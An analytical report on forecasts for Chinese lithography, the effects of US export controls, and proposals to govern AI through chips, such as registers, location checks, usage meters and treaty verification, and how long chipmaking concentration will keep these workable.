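ChinaTechNews, in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), presented Aishengna's machines as a refutation of the forecast, then barely a month old. The headline misstates the forecast, which gave 2032 as the earliest date and the mid-2030s as the middle of the range. The forecasters had also allowed for this kind of news, writing that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027 and that its machine would probably resemble ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009, which was suitable for 28 nm but some way from producing 7 nm chips in volume. Five machines for testing in 2026 are a long way from large-scale commercial use at 7 nm. JP Morgan's analysts similarly argued that building a handful of machines does not show they can run reliably over thousands of wafers.

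The news should still move the forecast slightly earlier. If Aishengna's 2026 machine really matches ASML's 2009 machine, China has reached that point a year earlier than the forecasters' comparison implied. If China then progresses at the pace ASML did from 2009 to 2015 or 2018, it would need another six to nine years, which moves the forecast from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035.

Other forecasts seem to disagree more than they do, because they concern different events:

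| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 2032–2038, in large-scale use at 7 nm | 2037–2044, in large-scale use at 5 nm |
| UBS, September 2026 | 2028–2031, machines in high-volume production | not within a decade |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | by 2030, fully Chinese machines | by 2030, "pre-commercial" |

UBS, the bank whose forecast TrendForce reported, based its view partly on a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers. It thinks China is about where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before EUV was used in production. UBS's dates for DUV are compatible with the earlier ones if fabs then need a few years to get the machines working at 7 nm. Patel's term "pre-commercial" could describe any EUV machine ASML had between 2006 and 2019.

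The RAND Forecasting Initiative and the prediction site Metaculus have also collected forecasts on Chinese lithography. The AI Futures Project finds the forecasts useful but sensitive to how the questions are worded and accompanied by little reasoning. For example, one Metaculus question is about a "fully functional" EUV machine, and a single prototype might meet that description many years before any fab depends on such machines.

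Chinese specialists have set similar goals. The article that called the tool industry weak proposed stable 14-nm production on Chinese equipment, and trial operation of an all-Chinese 7-nm line, under the five-year plan that ends in 2030. On that schedule, Chinese equipment would reach large-scale use at 7 nm in the early 2030s, which also best fits the other evidence. There is little reason to expect large-scale use of Chinese EUV machines before the late 2030s.

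### Whether export controls slowed China

SMIC's delay behind the leading chipmakers shows when the controls began to matter:

| Node | Leader | SMIC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 2014 (Intel) | 2019 | 5 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 (TSMC) | 2023 | 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 (TSMC) | late 2025, at lower density | at least 5 years |
| 3 nm | 2022 (TSMC) | not before 2030 | at least 8 years |

The last date follows from Epoch AI's view that SMIC cannot get beyond a 5-nm equivalent this decade without better lithography. Until recently, the controls did not increase SMIC's delay, because SMIC could use multipatterning to do what others had done. The delay grows once EUV becomes hard to replace. SMIC might have fallen behind at 3 nm anyway, as Intel did at 10 nm even though every tool was available to it. But Intel recovered with EUV machines, which SMIC cannot buy.

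Controls have also limited the number of AI chips China can make, most clearly through HBM. McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, argues that Huawei's weak results show they are working. His estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, under 3 percent of Nvidia's in the median case, is close to Epoch AI's. As a side effect of the controls, Huawei now pays SMIC instead of TSMC to make its best chips. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. China probably makes more of its AI chips itself than it would without controls, though it has fewer overall.

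In etching and deposition, the controls almost certainly sped up Chinese toolmaking. American Affairs notes that before the controls, Chinese firms chose the best technology available, regardless of country. The domestic share of equipment purchases then rose from about 10 to 35 percent in the three years to 2025. Subsidies and a boom in fab construction contributed, but the Big Fund had already been investing for eight years when the broad US controls began in 2022. The controls gave fabs a new reason to test Chinese machines and help improve them, because they could no longer count on American suppliers.

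This effect has been weaker in lithography. SMEE had state support for 16 years before the first controls and never produced a competitive machine, partly because fabs could buy better ones from ASML. After 2022, fabs could still buy many of ASML's immersion machines, so they still had little reason to try Chinese ones. The MATCH Act proposes a ban on sales and servicing, which would stop fabs from relying on ASML. China's output of advanced chips would probably be lower for several years, but Aishengna would gain customers with a strong reason to help it fix its machines.

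## 2021 to 2026: proposals to govern AI through chips

Controls on chipmaking equipment affect AI slowly, by limiting the chips a country can make years later. Researchers and officials have also proposed rules for finished AI chips and the data centres that hold them. This hardware-based governance ranges from restricting who can buy chips to building in functions that report or limit how people use them.

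### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the argument on which most of these proposals rest. AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, but compute is unusually easy to detect, withhold and measure. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed and memory. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps of the supply chain. The paper rates each input, and the trained model that results, on all four properties:

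| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | high | high | high | high |
| Data | low | medium | medium | low |
| Algorithms | low | low | medium | medium |
| Talent | medium | medium | low | medium |
| Trained model | low | medium | low | high |

The researchers based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. They argue that governments could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who can develop it, and enforce rules, but they disagree about which measures would be desirable.

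Sastry and colleagues describe concentration as strengthening the other three properties. It helps a government act on the whole supply of chips. A government can keep chips out of a whole country only if it can direct nearly every firm that sells them. It can keep a complete count only if it knows about every chip that leaves a factory, and it can change what chips do only if their designers comply. Individual clusters depend less on concentration. A 25-megawatt cluster would be just as visible if a hundred companies made its chips, and its owner could still keep people out.

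The number of suppliers makes a large difference when a rule needs all of them. If each has a 95 percent chance of complying, independently of the others, then

chance that all comply = 0.95^(number of suppliers)

That is 86 percent for three suppliers and 21 percent for thirty.

### What each proposal needs from the supply chain

| Proposal | What has to be few in number |
|---|---|
| Deny chips to a country | Sellers, all under governments that agree |
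| Register every new chip | Fabs and packaging plants |
| Build functions into chips | Designers, all willing or obliged to comply |
| Verify a treaty | Sites to inspect, both fabs and data centres |

A ban on selling chips to a country can work even if it has some gaps. China makes about 3 percent of the world's AI processing power itself, so a ban on foreign chips can still leave it far behind. A single large seller outside the ban would weaken it much more than China's own production does.

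A register would give each AI chip an identity and record its owners from manufacture to destruction. The record would naturally start at the packaging plant, since TSMC does most advanced packaging. The register would be small enough to manage, because Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia will make about 6 million AI chips in 2026, less than half the number of new cars Americans buy in a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers tracking new production much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.

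Adding built-in functions to chips depends more on designers than on fabs, because a foundry makes whatever circuit its customer has designed. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote, so one company could have put a new function into most AI chips. Nvidia now buys about half of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which suggests that a rule would also have to cover several other designers.

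A treaty would demand the most of states. Barnett describes one that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. States would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips to ensure they went only to those centres, and let other states verify compliance. They would also restrict research that made the limit less effective. Inspectors would need access to both fabs and data centres, but the concentration of chipmaking makes only the fabs easier to inspect. Most AI processing power is currently in relatively few large data centres, but states may refuse to let inspectors into military ones.

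### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by purpose and readiness. Seven monitor the use of compute, six verify what someone says about it, and seven enforce rules. Some appear at more than one level of readiness, because a simple version exists and a stronger one does not. The main examples are:

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
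|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power metering | On-site inspection | Export controls, limits on cloud access |
| Near-term, needs engineering | Location checks in software, chip registers, customer identity checks | Signed reports from security features already in chips | Broader controls on chipmaking inputs |
| Needs research | Usage meters on the chip | Proof of how a model was trained | Off-switches and licences in hardware |
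| Speculative | – | Joint control of training by several parties | Built-in limits on links between chips |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server whose position is known. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km of that server. Checks from several servers can narrow down its location. Brass and Aarne, cited by Ansari, estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already contains a secure area that could sign the replies.

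A usage meter would count the calculations a chip performs. In a design by James Petrie, each chip carries 10,000 small security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless a regulator renews it. Together, the blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of those in an H100 and about 0.1 percent of those in a Rubin. Moore's law has made the silicon for such a meter almost free, but nobody has built a working prototype. The H100 has counters that track similar quantities, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults.

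In proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between them. An inspector can then repeat short stretches of the training and check that each one leads from one saved copy to the next. Researchers have proposed protocols for this, but none is both provably secure and practical for the largest models.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Of the six that Ansari puts at the core of a treaty, inspections are possible now and controls on chipmaking inputs partly exist. The other four need research: usage meters, proof of training, hardware off-switches, and a sealed processor that would record what the AI chip beside it does. A government regulating domestic companies can rely mostly on cloud records, identity checks and licences, which exist or need only engineering.

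The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies may have made progress in private. The gap also depends on what a treaty allows. Barnett notes that states could, as a last resort, switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. This would require little new technology, but the states would lose the chips' economic benefits. The immature mechanisms are needed most for a treaty that lets states keep using their chips for some purposes but not others.

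### Controls on AI chips and their reversals

The United States began to restrict exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, alongside its controls on chipmaking tools, and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that met each set of limits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. The Trump administration had begun to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, in April. It said in July that it would grant them, and agreed in August to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

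Congress has since tried to limit the president's freedom to make such changes. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to remove an earlier measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Opinion shifted in 2026, and Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls when he met Xi Jinping in September, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported. Prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped to smuggle chips to China, which Megaspeed denies.

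On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill that contains the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools, and two measures on AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and block sales of Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that the government still allows the H200, which is one generation older, into China case by case. The bill would also require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

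The other measure, the Chip Security Act, would make businesses track their chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. The department could choose a location check, but inspections of the buyer's site would also count. The law could therefore begin with a method that already exists, as Ansari recommends. Rehman objects that a year is too long given how fast AI is advancing, and notes that the bill had shorter deadlines when it was introduced in May 2025.

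Chipmakers have given different answers in public and in private about whether location checks are possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the answer, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. Still, the account fits Ansari's rating of software checks as near-term. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location, but installing it is optional, so a regulator could not rely on it.

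Other rules use compute only as a threshold. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report large training runs and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ calculations a second, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. A cluster running at 10²⁰ calculations a second could reach the EU threshold in about 28 hours (100,000 seconds). Ansari points out that such rules depend on companies' own reports.

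### Objections to governing AI through chips

Monitoring compute can expose private data and business secrets. Supporters reply that cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. They could report large totals without looking at anyone's data or code. Sastry and colleagues would also exempt small-scale computing from the rules. These measures answer the objection for rules about the quantity of compute, but they work less well for rules about what a model learned or what it may do, because an inspector then needs some evidence of the computation itself. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

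The sovereignty objection is strongest against remote off-switches. A country that imports its AI chips would be giving a foreign government the power to shut down computers in its hospitals or banks. International nuclear inspectors have no comparable power, since they work with the consent of the states they inspect and cannot turn off a reactor. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked one out in detail. A country would give up much less by accepting a location check, which reports a chip's position without giving anyone control over it.

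Countries without chip industries also have little say in the rules. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day workshop with experts from universities, industry and government. It concludes that export controls and the high cost of entry shut smaller economies out of shaping AI, and it suggests public money for open-source hardware. The workshop collected opinions and did not measure how much of the exclusion comes from export controls. A country that cannot afford a large data centre would lack one even without the controls.

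Chip companies object that they will lose sales. The opinion article *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues for leaving the measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. Built-in functions could also put off buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a "back door", after US lawmakers had proposed tracking functions. In the short run the losses are probably small, because TSMC cannot make enough chips for all its customers and Nvidia can sell elsewhere what it does not sell to China. The losses would grow if demand for AI fell. Over a longer period, a ban on sales to China also leaves Chinese buyers to Huawei, which gains revenue and experience.

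The most difficult objection is that control over compute concentrates power. Sastry and colleagues warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip register, and that large AI companies might shape licensing rules to keep out competitors. They propose using controls only where acting after harm occurs would be too late, reviewing them regularly, and giving legal safeguards to those affected. Such limits help in a country with independent courts, but they offer little to foreigners who depend on that country's chips. Having so few suppliers makes the controls practical, but it also makes them easy to use for other purposes, as when the United States permitted sales of the H20 and H200 in exchange for a share of the revenue.

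## How long chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for hardware-based governance

Governments can withhold, count or modify AI chips only while they can reach nearly every firm that makes them. Ansari calls this the "concentration dependency" and warns that a system designed around a few manufacturers rests "on a foundation it cannot control". Barnett argues, for new chips in particular, that inspectors have few places to watch while a handful of fabs, memory makers and toolmakers supply the whole world. Each independent supply chain adds places that inspectors may not be able to enter. Some proposed mechanisms also take years to build, and chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough for them to work by the time they are ready.

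### Deployment dates and forecasts for China

Ansari's estimate for built-in functions comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. AI chips already have many of the necessary security features, but these would not stop a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand. The report gives leading chip firms 18 months to four years to fix this. Ansari adds four more years, from the same researchers, for the improved chips to spread widely enough. Work that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for Chinese lithography supply the last two rows below:

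| | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in functions widespread, if work starts now | mid-2032 | end of 2034 |
| Chipmaking no longer concentrated enough (Ansari) | 2032 | 2036 |
| Chinese immersion DUV in large-scale use at 7 nm | 2032 | 2038 |
| Chinese EUV in large-scale use at 5 nm | 2037 | 2044 |

Ansari's dates are a judgement about the spread of both chipmaking and methods for training a model across many sites. Even slow deployment would finish with more than two years to spare if only Chinese EUV mattered, but there might be no time to spare if Chinese immersion DUV mattered.

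The lithography forecasts are also too narrow to show how long hardware-based governance could work. They estimate when China could do without foreign lithography machines, but China already makes AI chips with imported ones. Those chips would have built-in governance functions only if China agreed to them, whether in 2032 or at any other date.

Some of the benefit could come sooner. CNAS proposes starting with software updates that tie an exported chip to a renewable licence. The next step would be chips that show visible damage if someone tampers with them, which is enough where inspectors can visit. Chips that resist tampering altogether would come last. A government that needs only the early stages depends much less on how concentrated chipmaking is in the mid-2030s.

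### What survives a second supply chain

A ban on selling chips to China weakens as China's own supply chain grows, because each chip China makes replaces one that other countries refused to sell. So far the ban has left China far behind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI processing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling.

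Registers and inspections can cover two supply chains if both states take part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which firms would document every transfer of components, and inspectors and cameras in the fabs would check that output matched declared capacity. Member states would license chip exports through an international authority. If China stayed out, a register would miss about 3 percent of new processing power in 2026, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s.

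Inspectors would also have to confirm that a fab makes the chip it has declared. A state could alter the design inside its own fab and so put the same hidden flaw into every chip on a production line. China would have as much reason to suspect this of chips from Arizona as the United States would of chips from Shanghai. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available defences, finds that none is sufficient alone, and recommends using several together.

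Built-in functions work only on chips whose makers comply. The United States can require them of Nvidia but not of Huawei, and buyers who dislike them would have a reason to choose Huawei. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a separate processor that sits beside the AI chip and proves to others how the chip has been used. They think its main advantages are in international governance. Two rival states could in principle put the same processor in their chips, and Ansari notes that its designers recommend open-source parts that anyone can examine. Reaching political agreement would then be a bigger obstacle than the number of manufacturers.

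### How good a second chain has to be

A government that uses chips to stay ahead of a rival needs to keep more computing power than the rival has. A much weaker supply chain can defeat a treaty that bans training above a set limit, because it only has to supply enough computing power to exceed that limit.

Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors. Suppose that a state wants the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and has to build it from Chinese chips:

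chips needed = 100,000 ÷ processing power of one chip, in H100s

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives power figures for Huawei's Ascend chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts before cooling, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. A building due there in 2028, which will use the newer Ascend 950DT, is expected to add the equivalent of 37,000 H100s and use 135 megawatts, or about 3.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. An actual H100 uses 1.25 kilowatts, based on the cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe.

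| | H100s per chip | Chips needed | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 100,000 | 125 MW |
| Ascend 910C and 910B | up to 0.8 | at least 125,000 | 210 MW |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 200,000 | 365 MW |

The Chinese cluster needs twice as many chips and nearly three times the electricity. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 240 megawatts would cost about $126 million a year, or 2 percent of the $6.4 billion that Horinger has cost so far. China also has plenty of power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the United States to stay ahead in the near term. It acknowledges that China has a big advantage in energy, but argues that a country needs chips before it needs electricity to run them.

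At 25 chips per wafer, the cluster's processor dies would take 8,000 wafers, about four days of SMIC's advanced capacity. Memory would take much longer. Chinese suppliers can provide enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of these chips in 2026, so the cluster would use up ten months of that supply.

Epoch AI adds that Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so Huawei's chips spend more time idle. If they did only two-thirds as much useful work as their specifications imply, the cluster would need 300,000 chips and about 550 megawatts. Huawei partly compensates by linking 384 chips into one fast system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. The Horinger cluster shows that large Ascend clusters are practical, although many of its chips probably contain dies from TSMC and memory from Korea. At 40 percent of its peak speed, the Horinger cluster could perform 10²⁵ calculations,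 the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in less than two days.

China cannot match Nvidia's total output by making more of its weaker chips, however. Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, and Huawei would need 46 million Ascend 950DTs to match that. Making them would take more than two and a half times SMIC's advanced capacity and about 190 times China's supply of high-bandwidth memory, and running them would take about 84 gigawatts of power. China's current supply chain therefore cannot end the American lead in computing power, but even without EUV lithography it could already supply enough chips for China to break a treaty that limits individual training runs.

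### Chips already sold and smuggled

Hardware-based governance can also weaken while chipmaking stays concentrated, because the chips already in use have none of the new functions and appear in no register. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the processing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, and few chips wear out, then

share of processing power in chips sold before a given date = 1 ÷ 2.5^(years since that date)

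This share is 40 percent after one year and 2.6 percent after four. If yearly sales stopped growing, it would be 29 percent after four years. An AI slump would therefore slow the spread of built-in functions, but it would also leave fewer new chips to track.

Older chips will make up a smaller share of the total, but their number won't fall. If sales keep growing at the same rate, Nvidia alone will have sold the equivalent of about 38 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for 380 clusters of 100,000. Most of the chips should be easy to find, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI processing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Barnett recommends keeping ownership concentrated by limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead.

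Smuggled chips are harder to find. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI processing power, and would raise China's share of the world total from 5 to about 8 percent. Part of the evidence is a gap in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

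Governments can also give up the advantage by allowing chip sales. McGuire calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more processing power than its own industry could make until 2028 or 2029. In these cases the supply chain is still as concentrated as ever, but governments have failed or declined to use that concentration.

### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms and data reduce the processing power needed to train a model of a given ability, and Barnett cites estimates of this reduction from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. By comparison, Moore's law at one doubling every two years gives a factor of 1.4. If a model takes 100,000 processors to train today, then

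processors needed after t years = 100,000 ÷ (yearly reduction)^t

| Yearly reduction | Time until 1,000 processors are enough | Time until 8 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives rates equivalent to 2.5-fold a year for image recognition, 2.7-fold for the initial training of language models and 3.2-fold for running them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold. It covers only models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages of training, and follows the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of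 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

One reason not to extrapolate the faster rates very far is that Epoch AI thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including text generated by stronger models. A developer who catches up this way needs someone else to have trained the stronger model, so a treaty that stopped frontier training would remove one source of progress.

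The size of the gain also seems to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer model designs at different amounts of training. For very small models, trained with 10¹⁶ calculations, ten years of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law brought to hardware. An earlier estimate for the whole field was 22,000-fold. Most of the measured gain comes from the switch to the transformer, a design whose advantage grows with model size. If so, a cap on training compute would also slow progress in efficiency. Epoch AI cautions that the result rests on small experiments and an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

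Even the 3-fold rate is a serious problem for mechanisms that take until the 2030s to deploy. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 processors today would need about 240 by mid-2032 and 15 by the end of 2034. Regulators could not use a register to find every group of 15 processors, because so few would fit in a cupboard. The falling number of processors needed therefore threatens limits on the capabilities of today's best models sooner than Chinese lithography does. Limits on the most advanced models of the 2030s would last longer if developers still need very large clusters to train them.

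Methods for training across many sites make hardware-based governance harder. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one case the computers exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognise as training. These models are much smaller than the best ones, and it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the frontier.

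Once a model has been trained, running it takes very few chips. Barnett puts the files of the largest openly released models at about one terabyte. Seven Ascend 950DTs, with 144 gigabytes of memory each, could hold one. A state also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Concentrated chipmaking therefore gives governments much more control over who can train a powerful model than over who can use one that has leaked.

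### A conflict over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan or a blockade of it could remove most of the world's supply of new AI chips at once, because TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, mostly in Taiwan. If Nvidia's output fell by 90 percent, to the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s a year, Huawei's unchanged output of 880,000 would go from 4 to 38 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also lost its supply of foreign memory chips, that ratio would be about 22 percent.

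China would not benefit overall. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US economy, presumably because its factories build so many imported chips into other goods. The United States would also keep the chips it already has. By Epoch AI's count, 72 percent of the AI processing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

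A conflict would damage governance in other ways. Barnett expects direct fighting between the United States and China to rule out even basic diplomacy, let alone mutual inspections. Each side would then rebuild as much of the supply chain as possible at home. Security would justify almost any price, and the chain might never return to its present form.

### New lithography methods and AI-assisted toolmaking

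ASML makes EUV light by hitting tin droplets with a laser, and several groups are trying other methods. Their effect on concentration depends on who succeeds:

- The American company xLight wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and pipe it to ASML's machines inside a fab. This would make ASML's machines more productive and leave its monopoly on them intact.
- Substrate, an American company separate from the publication that helped write the lithography forecast, is developing its own X-ray machines. If they worked, ASML would have a rival under US jurisdiction.
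- Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing also want to use an accelerator, by a method called steady-state microbunching, and have reportedly received money for a test site. Success would give China a light source that does not depend on copying ASML's.

Only the Tsinghua project would directly weaken the allied governments' control. It would supply only the light, so China would still need mirrors, masks, resists and a working scanner. The AI Futures Project advises heavy scepticism about China's work on alternative methods but does not rule it out. Barnett also considers whether AI chips could be made without huge fabs, but thinks this unlikely soon because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

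AI could shorten the work on conventional machines. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which AI agents can already help to write. Better simulations could replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run the remaining ones faster. How much time this saves depends on how much of the work AI can speed up:

new duration = old duration × (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Based on a comparison with ASML's machines, the AI Futures Project expects Chinese EUV machines to be in large-scale use in 2037 to 2039, ten to twelve years from the start of 2027. If AI made half the work ten times faster, the remaining time would fall to about five and a half to six and a half years, which would move the date to 2032 or 2033. If AI sped up only a quarter of the work by the same factor, the date would be 2034 to 2036.

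Those shares are guesses, and the lower one seems more likely for the hardest stage, when engineers have to run thousands of wafers to find out why a machine fails. Even so, AI adds more uncertainty to the EUV forecast than any of the alternative light sources does. AI would also help ASML and the designers of governance mechanisms, but not equally at every stage. It can shorten the 18 months to four years needed to develop the mechanisms, but the four years they take to spread depend on how fast customers buy new chips.

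### What governments should do about concentration

Barnett treats concentration as an asset to preserve, because governments do not yet know whether they will want to restrain AI and can keep the option now with little sacrifice. Barnett judges that the ability to track new chips would be difficult to recover once lost, and would allow exports of chipmaking tools only to countries likely to accept inspections later. The main objection is that export controls can erode the concentration they are meant to protect. CNAS warned in 2024 that broad controls could push other countries to remove American firms from their supply chains. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict controls speed up the rival's own development and overly loose ones let buyers evade them. China's record supports the CNAS warning much more for etching and deposition tools than for lithography.

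Ansari sees the chip industry's concentration as a shrinking opportunity and argues that, because nobody can guarantee it will last, chip firms and governments should build verification functions into chips while a few designers can still reach most of the market. CNAS points out that governments would not have to use the functions immediately. This supports starting development early more than it supports relying on the functions. The expense of a prototype is small compared with the loss if the opportunity is missed, but the functions would not cover Huawei's chips or chips already sold.

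Akimitsu sees concentration as a vulnerability, because a single earthquake, war or export ban could cut off an input that nobody else can supply and harm everyone who depends on it. Akimitsu finds that the supply of minerals is most concentrated at the refining stage and least concentrated in the deposits themselves, so people created the concentration and industrial policy can reduce it. The same is true of fabs, because companies and governments chose where to build them.

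Reducing this risk need not conflict much with governance. A fire in Taiwan matters less if TSMC also has fabs in Arizona and Japan, but a regulator still deals with the same company and with governments that already cooperate. Security of supply requires more than one site, while governance mainly requires a small number of firms and willing governments. The two aims conflict when a country wants its own toolmakers and chipmakers so that it doesn't need anyone else's permission. The dispute over the MATCH Act has given European governments a reason to want that independence.

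A treaty could replace part of what concentration now provides. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring memory production, processor fabrication and all later stages, in China as well as elsewhere. If two governments agree to monitoring, it can cover two separate supply chains. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Of the four approaches, this is the only one China has much reason to support, because it does not require China to stay behind in chipmaking.

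The proposed treaty's weakness is that a country could join, build up its chipmaking under the treaty and then withdraw with fabs that would produce chips for years, a risk the proposal itself acknowledges. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise says it is hard to design shared export controls that would survive a member's decision to break them. If monitoring failed, the proposal would fall back on banning the production of all new AI chips. A ban would be simpler to verify, since an idle fab uses little electricity, but every member's economy would have to go without the growth in computing that people had come to expect.
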